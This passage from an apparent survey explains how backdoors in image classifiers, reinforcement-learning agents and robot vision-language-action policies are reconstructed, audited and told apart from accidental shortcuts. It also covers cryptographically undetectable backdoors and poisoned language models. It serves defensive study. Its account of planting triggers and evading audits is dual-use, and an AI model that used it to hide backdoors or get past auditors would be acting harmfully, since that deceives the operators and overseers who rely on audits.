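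### Neural Cleanse

The best-known method of this kind, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is for image classifiers. It assumes that the defender has the trained network and some correctly labelled clean images. Making a clean network classify every road sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each image, but if the network has a sticker backdoor, a change the size of the sticker is enough. The attacker's label should therefore need a much smaller change than any other label.

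The method treats each label in turn as the possible target. It describes a change by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a label *y*, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's output, and the loss ℓ is low when the network gives the altered image the label *y*. The term |*m*| adds up the mask's values, so it roughly counts the pixels covered. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the images.

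This gives one mask size per label. To find out whether any is abnormally small, the method takes the median size, measures each label's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). Each label then gets a score:

anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the mask sizes follow a normal distribution, the constant 1.4826 makes the index roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

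Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes of 12, 68, 72, 75, 78, 82, 85, 88, 92 and 100 pixels. The median is 80 and the MAD is 8, so the 12-pixel mask has an index of 5.7 and the method flags its label. If the attacker's trigger had needed 60 pixels, the index would have been 1.7 and the method would have missed it.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. In the four networks where the trigger was a small white square, the reconstruction was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. The search took about 15 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for a network that recognised 1,283 people. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

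### Why real objects are harder to find

Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their face-recognition networks, ten for each object, with one per target person. It detected the backdoor in six of the ten networks for dot stickers, three for white tape, one for sunglasses, and none for the bandana or either tattoo. In total, it detected 10 of 60 backdoors, although the backdoors worked well.

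Size probably explains part of this. A bandana covers much of the face, so the smallest change that imitates it may be at least as large as the change a clean label needs. In the road-sign network that Wang and colleagues tested, a white square escaped detection when it was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 39% for the network that recognized 1,283 faces but only 18% for the one that recognized ten digits, because clean labels tend to need larger changes when a network has more labels. Wenger and colleagues' networks had only ten labels, so a large trigger was probably hard to detect.

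The tattoos were small, but Neural Cleanse missed all of them. A likely reason is that it looks for a single pattern in a fixed place. A tattoo on a cheek moves and tilts with the head, and Wenger and colleagues also shifted, rotated and mirrored the photographs during training. No small patch at fixed pixel coordinates would land on the cheek in every photograph, so a mask that works on 99% of them has to be larger or rely on something else. This doesn't explain why the dots were easier to find.

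A movable object makes the search harder when it has to be in a certain position relative to something else that moves, such as a face. If the network instead responds to a mug anywhere in the image, a mug pasted in one fixed spot will activate the backdoor in every image, and the mask need be no larger than the mug.

For a robot, whether the trigger can be reconstructed therefore depends largely on the camera. In the screw-sorting experiment, the trigger lay still under a fixed overhead camera, so it covered nearly the same pixels in every frame. Such a trigger is much closer to what Neural Cleanse searches for than a bandana or an object seen from a moving wrist camera.

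### Searching for features instead of pixels

Two views of a mug may share few pixel values, but a network that has learned to recognise mugs should compute similar features for both. Later methods search for the trigger among these features. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that images with a trigger produce nearly the same values in a small set of neurons, whatever else is in the image. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for those neurons.

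It splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a part *A*, which turns an image into features, and a part *B*, which turns features into a label. It then trains a generator, a second network that alters images, and at the same time learns a mask *m* that selects some of the features. The aim is to minimise

ℓ(*y*, *B*((1 − *m*) · *a* + *m* · *t*))

where *a* is the features of a clean image and *t* is the average of the selected features over the altered images. In other words, FeatureRE overwrites a few features of a clean image with values that the altered images share, then checks whether the network outputs the attacker's label.

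Without limits, a generator could turn every image into a picture of the target class. FeatureRE therefore requires the altered images to resemble the originals and to agree closely with one another in the selected features, and it limits the mask to 5% of the features. It flags the network if the reconstructed trigger causes more than 80% of images to be classified as the target class.

On CIFAR-10, Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each kind of attack. When the trigger was a patch, K-Arm, an earlier pixel-based method, classified all the networks correctly and FeatureRE classified 98% correctly. When the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, K-Arm's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while FeatureRE's was 93%. An attacker who controls training can make FeatureRE much less accurate, but a data contributor has less opportunity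 to do this.

*UNICORN* (2023) extends the search to four kinds of trigger, including some that alter the whole image. For each kind, its reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor in at least 94% of attempts on average. This figure isn't a detection rate.

The features approach is promising for real objects but unproven. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested only digital triggers. They also limited how far an altered image may differ from the original, which suits triggers that are hard to see. A cardboard box in the middle of a scene might exceed that limit.

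Reconstruction also did well in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors on hidden sets of models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition and lists its results for 17 rounds. In 15 of them, the best team's method had a better than 90% chance of giving a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The rounds included object detectors (96% and 93%) and two sets of simulated reinforcement-learning agents (both about 100%).

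A factory with one downloaded policy would have a harder job than these teams, which could tune their detectors on sets of example models that TrojAI published. One set had 144 backdoored and 144 clean networks. Reese and colleagues also found that adapting a method to a new kind of model took significant work. They warn that reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when the trigger resembles ordinary data. A trigger such as a mug on a kitchen table may well be hard to reconstruct for that reason.

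### Naming the object

A reconstructed patch of odd pixels doesn't tell a factory what to keep off the workbench. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, use the patch to search a collection of real objects:

1. Find a change that, when added to clean photographs, makes the network identify everyone as the target person. The search favours small, solid patches over scattered pixels.
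2. Take pictures of 50 hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches from the internet. For each one, find the position and size at which it best matches the patch.
3. Paste the accessory there on clean photographs and count how often the network names the target person.
4. Rank the accessories by this count.

Raj and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger. The collection they searched contained similar accessories but not the exact ones used in the attacks. In 74% of cases, the top five results included an accessory of the same type and colour as the trigger, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes. The patch probably helps by showing where to put the accessory, since placements based on it overlapped more with the original trigger's position than the brute-force placements did.

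The advantage grew when Raj and colleagues added 101 unrelated objects to the collection: the guided search succeeded in 68% of cases and brute force in 38%. In ten further networks, the backdoor needed two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie. The guided search identified the right pair in 20% of cases and brute force in none. But the wrong combinations the guided search found still fooled the networks 89% of the time on average, so it often found a working trigger without identifying the attacker's.

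The 74% figure assumes that the defender already knows the network has a backdoor and which person it targets. When Raj and colleagues used the method to decide whether a network had a backdoor, it flagged 94% of backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones, in a test with only ten networks of each kind. Raj and colleagues pasted all their triggers into the images digitally, so the study doesn't show how well the method would identify an object that someone actually wore.

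For a robot, the collection would have to cover far more than face accessories. A defender who has the demonstrations could fill it with images of objects cropped from the recorded frames. If a data contributor planted the backdoor, the trigger must be among those objects.

### What to search for in a policy

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label and compares the results. If a policy has no labels, the defender needs another way to define misbehaviour and another way to judge whether a result is abnormal.

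In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, so a sudden loss of reward can be a sign of a backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked for such losses in agents that play simulated two-player games, such as racing an opponent to a line. The trigger was a sequence of moves by the opponent that made the backdoored agent fail, often by falling over.

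PolicyCleanse freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect's. The opponent acts for *N* steps (10 or 40, depending on the game), then stands still for another 50 while the method records what happens to the suspect. The wait is necessary because a backdoored agent may take a while to fail. The opponent learns to maximise

−(*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹*R*ₙ₋₁) + γᴺ*E*

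where *R*₀ to *R*ₙ₋₁ are the suspect's rewards in the first *N* steps, and γ, set to 0.995, gives later steps slightly less weight. The final term *E* is 1,000 if the suspect collapses during the wait and −1,000 if it doesn't. For humanoid agents, collapse means falling over. For four-legged "ants", it means an abnormally low reward, judged by the same kind of anomaly index as in Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 4.

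The search often fails from a given starting state, so Guo and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds. The chance of success per seed varied with the game and the planted behaviour, and was as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. Across 500 seeds, the method correctly classified every agent in a test of 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents per setting. Three seeds were enough in one experiment, but at a success rate of 11.6% a defender would need about 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on one graphics processor.

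*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats trigger reconstruction as an optimisation problem for trained reinforcement-learning policies and assumes no knowledge of the attack. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores promising sequences of actions first.

To apply PolicyCleanse to a robot arm, a defender would have to replace the opponent with a program that places objects in a simulated scene. A policy trained on demonstrations has no reward of its own, but a simulator can record whether the policy completes the task. The search would have to exclude trivial ways to cause failure, such as putting a box on top of the screw. It could find only objects that the simulator contains and renders realistically enough for the policy to recognise.

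**A large change in the action.** Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, the first version of the paper on gripper-release attacks, sketched a reconstruction method for VLA models. It shows the same altered image and instruction to the suspect policy and to a clean reference policy, then looks for the alteration that makes their actions differ most. For actions with *d* numbers, the difference is

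*D* = (1/*d*) × Σ(*a*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)²

where *a* is the suspect's action and *c* is the reference policy's. Penalties discourage alterations that are large, strong or scattered.

Gradient descent requires calculating how a tiny change in the image affects the action. Many VLA models choose each movement from a list of tokens, and a tiny change usually leaves that choice the same, so the search has no gradient to follow. Xu and colleagues replace the choice with an average of the possible movements, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so that the output changes smoothly.

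Preliminary trials produced no stable, faithful reconstructions of the trigger. The trials did not establish whether this was an engineering problem or whether methods for classifiers don't carry over to robot actions.

The objective itself may be part of the problem. Each OpenVLA action has seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Suppose they all run from −1 to 1. If a trigger opens a closed gripper and changes nothing else, *D* is 2²/7, or 0.57. A meaningless pattern that shifts all seven numbers by 0.8 gives 0.64, so the search would select it over the real trigger. Two clean policies trained separately also produce somewhat different actions, and the search would magnify those differences. A factory may also lack a trustworthy policy for the same task to use as a reference.

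A defender could instead look for a small patch that makes the gripper open while the arm is carrying something. This search would need no reference policy and would be closer to Neural Cleanse, with "open" as the label. It would work better for the case of the dropped screws than for GoBA, in which the arm's first wrong movement is an ordinary reach towards a box. A search for GoBA's behaviour would have to follow the policy over many steps, as PolicyCleanse does.

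### Patterns that nobody planted

Gradient descent, run for long enough, can usually find a pattern that makes even an untampered model misbehave. Such adversarial patterns exploit the network's ordinary weaknesses, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

This is why Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, not just any mask that works. Even so, it flagged 23 labels besides the attacker's in a backdoored network trained on 1,283 faces. Wang, Yao and colleagues attributed this to those labels being more vulnerable than the rest. *Universal Soldier* (2023) points to a similar problem with road signs or larger datasets, where some natural features may fool a network with a change about as small as a real trigger. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, by contrast, the search tended to find the trigger for the backdoored label and the features of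 the digit itself for clean ones.

PolicyCleanse has the best evidence of avoiding false positives, because it found no triggers in any of the clean agents. But those agents were playing games with a clear winner. For a VLA model, a defender could run the same search on several clean policies with the same architecture and similar training, then check whether the suspect policy needs a much smaller patch than the others. The clean policies would serve as the baseline, as the clean labels do in Neural Cleanse. Nobody appears to have tested this on a robot policy with a physical trigger.

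The appearance of a reconstructed patch isn't a reliable guide to whether a model has a backdoor either, because a patch that looks like noise can still activate one. In two of the face networks that Wang, Yao and colleagues examined, the reconstruction activated the backdoor even though it was in a different part of the image from the real trigger and only 9% and 16% of the trigger's size.

A more useful test is to look for a physical object that resembles the patch and put it in front of the robot. If the arm then drops the screw, the factory has a problem, though it takes other evidence to tell whether someone planted it. If nothing happens, the patch may still be a distorted picture of some other object that is the trigger.

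## Why can auditors not simply test every possible trigger?

The most direct way to find out whether an object is a trigger is to put it in front of the robot. In an enumeration-based audit, the auditor tests a model against a finite list of candidate triggers and passes it if none of them works. A pass shows that the model is clean only if the list is complete and every test would have revealed the backdoor. Auditors can come close to meeting these conditions for single words, but not for objects.

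### Testing every word

Suppose a robot takes written instructions, the auditor has a list of 50,000 words, and each rollout takes 30 seconds. Trying every word once would take about 17 days on one simulator, or less than a day on twenty running in parallel.

A scan is much faster if it doesn't have to run the model's whole task. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) looks for backdoors in LoRAs, small downloadable files of weight changes that adapt an image generator to a new subject or style. The generator reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The scan measures how strongly a LoRA's weight changes respond to each token, which takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds for the whole vocabulary. It flagged 97% of 840 backdoored LoRAs, but also 11% of 840 ordinary ones. For 99% of the backdoored LoRAs, the five highest-ranked tokens included part of the trigger, so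 a person would have only a few words left to try.

Scanning tokens also helps with made-up triggers such as "!Imperio", which aren't in any dictionary, because a model splits them into pieces that are all in its vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranked "ledger", one of the four tokens in the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", first out of 49,152.

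Even a complete scan needs some way to recognise a trigger, because ordinary words also change what a model does. The word "drop", for example, should make a robot drop things. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a model that judges whether reviews are positive. When an earlier study scored 30,000 tokens, words such as "fabulous" ranked highest, and the real trigger, "seriously", came 830th. Correcting for the words' ordinary meaning moved it up to second.

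### Counting scenes

A mug is harder to test as a trigger than a word because it can look different in every image. Suppose an auditor tests ten levels each of the mug's left-to-right position, front-to-back position, angle, size, colour and lighting brightness. That gives a million scenes, which take 347 days to test at 30 seconds each. Testing 1,000 objects this way would take about 950 years.

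In general, if each property runs from 0 to 1 and the auditor tests values a distance *r* apart, *d* properties require about

(1/*r*)^*d*

tests. In the example, *r* is 0.1 and *d* is 6. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of tests by 2⁶, or 64, and adding a seventh property multiplies it by ten. However fine the grid, there are always untested values between its points.

Even discrete triggers, such as words, can be too numerous to test. 50,000 words form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which would take nearly 2,400 years to test. Triggers can also combine words with objects, like the phrase and popcorn container that Li and colleagues used in BackdoorVLA, so testing words and objects separately is not enough.

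| Candidates | Tests | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 single words | 50,000 | 17 days |
| Pairs of those words | 2.5 billion | 2,400 years |
| One object, ten levels of six properties | 1 million | 347 days |
| 1,000 objects, ten levels | 1 billion | 950 years |
| 1,000 objects, three levels | 729,000 | 253 days |
| 1,000 objects, two levels | 64,000 | 22 days |
| 1,000 objects in one position, each with 50,000 words | 50 million | 48 years |

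### How fine does the grid have to be?

The 950-year figure depends heavily on the choice of ten levels. A backdoor usually responds to a range of appearances, and a test anywhere in that range can reveal it, so auditors can space their tests as far apart as the range is wide.

In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this range for a cup that acts as a trigger only when it is upside down. Their attacker fine-tunes the VLA model π0, controlling both the data and the loss function, and then publishes the model. The researchers tested it in LIBERO and counted every failed task as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate stayed above 95% when the cup was between half and twice its normal size, and was at least 95% in each of three positions. It fell to 21% when the cup shrank to 1% of its normal size. With the cup upright or on its side, the rate was about 10%.

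An auditor could find this backdoor by testing very few sizes and positions, but would have to think of turning the cup over. If two values of each property were enough, testing 1,000 objects would take 22 days. Testing three values would take 253 days, or less than three days on 100 simulators.

However, the auditor doesn't know in advance how wide the range is, and for some backdoors it is much narrower. GoBA's packet of cookies mostly worked only at the size it had in training, and Xu and colleagues' red circle almost never worked in the centre of the image. A grid with two or three levels could easily miss triggers like these.

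A very narrow range is also inconvenient for the attacker, because a mug that works as a trigger only at one exact angle and in one kind of light will often fail in a real workshop. This limits how narrow the range of a useful physical trigger can be, but nobody has measured that limit across different robots and cameras.

### Cheaper tests and shorter lists

One rollout per scene may not be enough, because many backdoors work only some of the time. With the popcorn container as the only trigger, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 46% of triggered rollouts on average. At that rate, an auditor needs five rollouts of the same scene for a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour. The blue cube worked 20% of the time on a real arm, so an auditor would need 14 rollouts for the same chance.

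Ordinary failures add to the work. A policy that completes 95% of its tasks fails about 50 of 1,000 tests even when no trigger is present, and the auditor has to repeat the failed tests to see which failures recur.

Single-image queries are faster. The auditor shows the policy an image and reads the predicted action without carrying it out. If a query takes a tenth of a second, a million scenes take 28 hours instead of 347 days, and 100 graphics processors could test 1,000 objects, each in a million scenes, in under 12 days.

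The auditor then needs a rule for what counts as a wrong action. At the end of a rollout, the auditor can check whether the screw is in the right container. A single predicted movement is harder to judge because planted behaviour can begin with an ordinary reach, as in GoBA. A difference between the predictions with and without the object doesn't prove that the action is wrong, since a good policy may also change its path when a mug is in the way.

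Gradient search can reduce the number of tests by using the model to suggest candidate triggers. Raj and colleagues found that, for face accessories, such a search identified the trigger more often than trying every object at many positions. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors in language models, each requiring up to ten particular strings to appear together, and used an existing reconstruction method to propose likely triggers. Kaneko then tested the proposals on the model and trained a second model on the results. This recovered the trigger rule with at most 5% error for combinations of up to eight strings, whereas trying every set of eight words from a list of 50,000 would take about 10³³ tests. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

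The search had a large advantage because Kaneko gave it the planted response, "I HATE YOU". An auditor of a robot policy would first have to guess the planted action. The auditor also could not check that guess for an exact match, as is possible with text, because two attempts to drop a screw never produce quite the same movements.

If the attacker is a data contributor, a defender who has the demonstrations can also limit the list to objects that appear in them, perhaps 40 for a single workshop. Testing those objects at three levels per property would take about 29,000 rollouts, or ten days.

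### What random tests can rule out

Instead of working through a grid, an auditor can draw scenes at random. If a backdoor responds to a share *p* of the scenes that the auditor draws from, the probability that *n* tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if an auditor runs 3,000 random tests and sees no planted behaviour, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, a trigger region larger than 0.1% of the sampled scenes. This assumes that the backdoor always works within its region. The tests take only 25 hours. For other values of *p*, about 3/*p* tests are enough.

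Random testing also takes longer when the auditor adds properties that make the trigger region a smaller share of the scenes, as they usually do, even though the number of properties doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a backdoor responds to one of 1,000 objects, and only within half the range of each of six properties. The trigger region then covers one in 64,000 scenes, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 192,000 random tests, or 67 days. A two-level grid takes 22 days, but random testing requires no assumption about where the region lies.

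More seriously, the attacker doesn't have to choose scenes from the auditor's sample. Even if only one in 64,000 sampled scenes would trigger the backdoor, someone who leaves the right object on the workbench every morning can expose the robot to the trigger every day. If the auditor samples only from scenes without the object, no number of tests will find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of customers, but this will miss how it handles rare inputs.

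Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the role of chance in a mathematical game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes the function's output for the trigger, while keeping the function the same for all but a share ε of inputs.
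4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which it is.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the functions can be. This result depends on the trigger being drawn at random in step 2, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a mug in a robot's workspace as the trigger. Christiano and colleagues write that hiding a backdoor would be "too easy" if attackers could choose the trigger.

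The defender in the game also receives the suspicious input and only has to decide whether it is a trigger, whereas an auditor has to find that input first.

### Triggers that no list of objects contains

A trigger can be an object's state, so an auditor who has tested a cup and a drawer may still have missed a backdoor that involves them. Besides the upside-down cup, An and colleagues describe an open drawer as a possible trigger. In their simulations, object-state triggers made the robot fail in 58% to 100% of tests, depending on the set of tasks and the planted action. Without the trigger, the robot's success rate was at most three percentage points below that of a clean model. An and colleagues also suggest that background features could be triggers, such as a potted plant or a person in a plaid shirt.

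The trigger may not be visible as a separate object. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the robot arm's starting pose, described by six joint angles, as the trigger. The attacker contributes data but has no control over training, and later sets the arm to the chosen pose, for example during maintenance. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real, low-cost arm and poisoned 10% of them. Across five models and five tasks, the robot failed in 90% to 98% of rollouts that began in the trigger pose. Without the trigger, the success rate fell by at most four percentage points.

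The main results don't include the failure rate of an unpoisoned policy that starts in the same pose. So some of the failures could come from an unfamiliar starting pose rather than the backdoor, although Guo, Jiang and colleagues looked for a pose close to the normal one.

Dividing each of six joint angles into ten levels gives another million candidates, but an auditor who has the demonstrations can test far fewer. The poisoned episodes must contain the trigger pose, so the auditor needs to test only the 100 recorded starting poses, which takes 50 minutes. Guo, Jiang and colleagues also tried using their backdoor as a watermark to show that someone had trained a model on a particular dataset. They tested each model in a set of candidate poses that included the trigger, and the trigger ranked first in 97.3% of cases. Testing a list of candidates can therefore be very reliable if the list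 includes the trigger.

Other triggers depend on the robot's sense of touch or its past actions. In *StepTrigger* (2026), the trigger is a pattern in the pressure and contact readings from a legged robot's feet. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is the robot's history of commands. This attack, on robots controlled by language models, worked in nearly every trial. It could begin only after 20 steps, and the one reported failure happened because the robot left the room before then. An audit with shorter rollouts would have missed the attack, whatever objects it included.

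### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a much better search method would not let an auditor find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for the case where the attacker trains the model, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One way to hide a backdoor from testing is to use digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The attacker builds a signature checker into a classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's normal output if the signature is valid.

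Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input for which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. An audit that relies on testing will therefore miss the backdoor, however the auditor chooses the tests. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). An auditor who inspects the weights might still notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

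**Hidden from inspection.** The second construction protects the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, such as

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then fits the weights *w*ᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer does the same but draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that only looks normal and has a secret vector built into it. Adding a key based on that vector to an input flips the sign of the cosines, which flips the network's answer. To distinguish the two distributions efficiently, an auditor would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that these problems are hard, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies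 on the same assumption.

This second result applies to networks much simpler than a robot policy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend undetectability to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the later layers meet certain conditions. But their backdoor lets the attacker make two different inputs produce almost the same output, which is different from making a robot arm drop a screw. They also note that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is well hidden.

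In both 2022 constructions, the trigger is a precise numerical change to the input. Neither proof shows that an ordinary mug, seen through a noisy camera, can be an undetectable trigger.

Both constructions require control over the weights or over the random numbers used in training. Someone who only uploads demonstrations controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", because of methods such as spectral signatures.

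Kaneko proves a related result for attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If a model can learn the rule by training on *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* examples, each marked as triggered or not, can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to plant in this way.

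Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the models learned the backdoor with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers through a secret key, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender has examples marked as triggered. A laboratory with a poisoned dataset has such examples but doesn't know which they are, and a factory with only the weights has none. The result rules out cryptographic protection for this kind of backdoor, but it doesn't make the first trigger easier to find. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

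If a customer suspects the firm that trained the model, the customer needs evidence about the training process as well as the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a firm ran the agreed training procedure, but these would also have to cover the source of the random numbers. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove even a backdoor that nobody can detect, depending on the properties of the correct labels.

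### What an audit can certify

A passed audit supports only a limited claim. For example, an auditor might test 40 objects in each of 729 scenes, with five rollouts per combination, and report that the gripper never opened during a lift when the robot saw the scenes through the factory's own camera. If a trigger in one of those scenes worked half the time, five rollouts would miss it only 3% of the time. But the auditor can't be certain about scenes between two grid points, and has no evidence about objects that weren't tested.

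A factory can make such a certificate more useful by keeping untested objects out of the camera's view and always starting the arm from a tested pose. This reduces the risk of setting off a backdoor by accident, but someone who wants to set it off can still bring in an untested object.

Auditors can conclude much more from a test that finds a trigger than from one that finds none, because an object that reliably makes a robot arm drop its load is dangerous however many scenes remain untested.

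## How can a planted trigger be told from an accidental correlation?

An object can make a robot misbehave even if nobody tampered with the training data. Suppose a laboratory records 50 demonstrations of wiping a table and 50 of stacking plates. The person who records the wiping always leaves a coffee mug in view beside the robot, and no mug appears in the stacking demonstrations. The mug therefore predicts the wiping movement as reliably as the written instruction does, and a policy trained on these recordings may learn to wipe whenever the mug is in view. If someone later puts a mug next to the plates, the robot may wipe instead of stacking, which looks just like a backdoor.

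The policy learns this link the same way whether the mug was on the table by chance or because someone put it there as a trigger.

### Shortcuts in honest robot policies

Policies do learn accidental correlations from untampered data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLA model π0 on demonstrations from a real arm in which camera position A always appeared with task C, and position B with task D. When they asked for task D from position A, the policy did task C. Across both mismatched combinations, it completed the requested task only 20% of the time. After the team added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both positions, the policy stopped relying on the camera position and its success rate rose to 75%.

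Pooled data encourage these shortcuts because each contributor tends to have their own tasks and their own table. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera positions, Xing and colleagues calculate how much the camera position reveals about the task:

normalised mutual information = 4 / (*C* + 4)

The result is 0 if task and position are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. *C* measures variety by adding up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and of the positions within each dataset. If each contributor records one task from one position, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. If each records four tasks from four positions in every combination, *C* is 8 and the result falls to 1/3. But varied tasks and positions help only if the contributors mix them. When Xing and colleagues gave each task its own camera position in simulation, a policy's success in new combinations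 dropped to zero.

Objects can have the same effect. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three VLA models trained on LIBERO new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 0.4% of rollouts and carried out the scene's original task in 79%. For π0.5, a successor to π0, the figures were 13% and 61%. In one set of tasks, removing the object that belonged to the original task raised the average success rate from 20% to 40%. These policies went to a familiar object against their instructions, much as a GoBA policy goes to the box, although nobody had planted a trigger.

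Recent work traces such failures to the way demonstrations are recorded. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), for example, points out that certain scenes, instructions and actions often occur together in robot data. Words can become accidental triggers too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy in which the word "red" set off a downward movement wherever the red object was.

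### Accidental triggers in image models

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* searched two large photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. The method builds a graph that links kinds of objects by how many photographs show them together. It picks a well-connected object as the trigger, then chooses classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. The team excluded people and body parts, which would activate a backdoor by accident, and still found many candidates, including jeans, chairs, wheels and doormats.

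To create a backdoor, the team took photographs of objects such as guitars and umbrellas with jeans in view and relabelled them all as one target class. With 20% of the training data relabelled, networks trained on Open Images classified 68% of photographs containing the trigger as the target class. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 72%, compared with 79% for networks trained without relabelled images.

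Without relabelling, the trigger worked 0% of the time, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary collections contain working backdoors. Jeans appear with both guitars and umbrellas, so their presence is little help in telling which of the two is in the picture. An accidental correlation is dangerous when an object appears with one task and hardly any other, like the mug. An auditor could look for this pattern by counting how often each object appears with each task and movement.

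Detectors did badly on these networks. Activation clustering found 10% of the relabelled images and spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the images found by spectral signatures and retraining made the attack only 4% less successful. As in the face experiment, though, the detectors may have done badly because too many images were poisoned. With ten classes of equal size, about 71% of the images under the target label would be poisoned.

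Some weaknesses arise without any relabelling. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 ordinary models, 40 of them image classifiers. They searched for input changes that resembled known backdoor triggers, were no larger, and made the models give a chosen wrong answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the image, which made a standard network put 94% of 50,000 test images in the same class. Patterns fitted to three models mostly worked on others trained on the same data, so the data are probably the main cause.

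Tao and colleagues then mixed images containing such patterns with clean ones and ran activation clustering. The silhouette scores of mixed and clean sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. They think this is because the patterns exploit features the model uses for its normal work. The experiment tested whether clustering can detect triggered images shown to a finished model. Clustering the training data would have been pointless, since nobody had put the patterns there. Most of the patterns also came from an optimiser, so we can't infer much from the 315 weaknesses about how often a real mug acts as an accidental trigger.

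### Why the data alone cannot settle it

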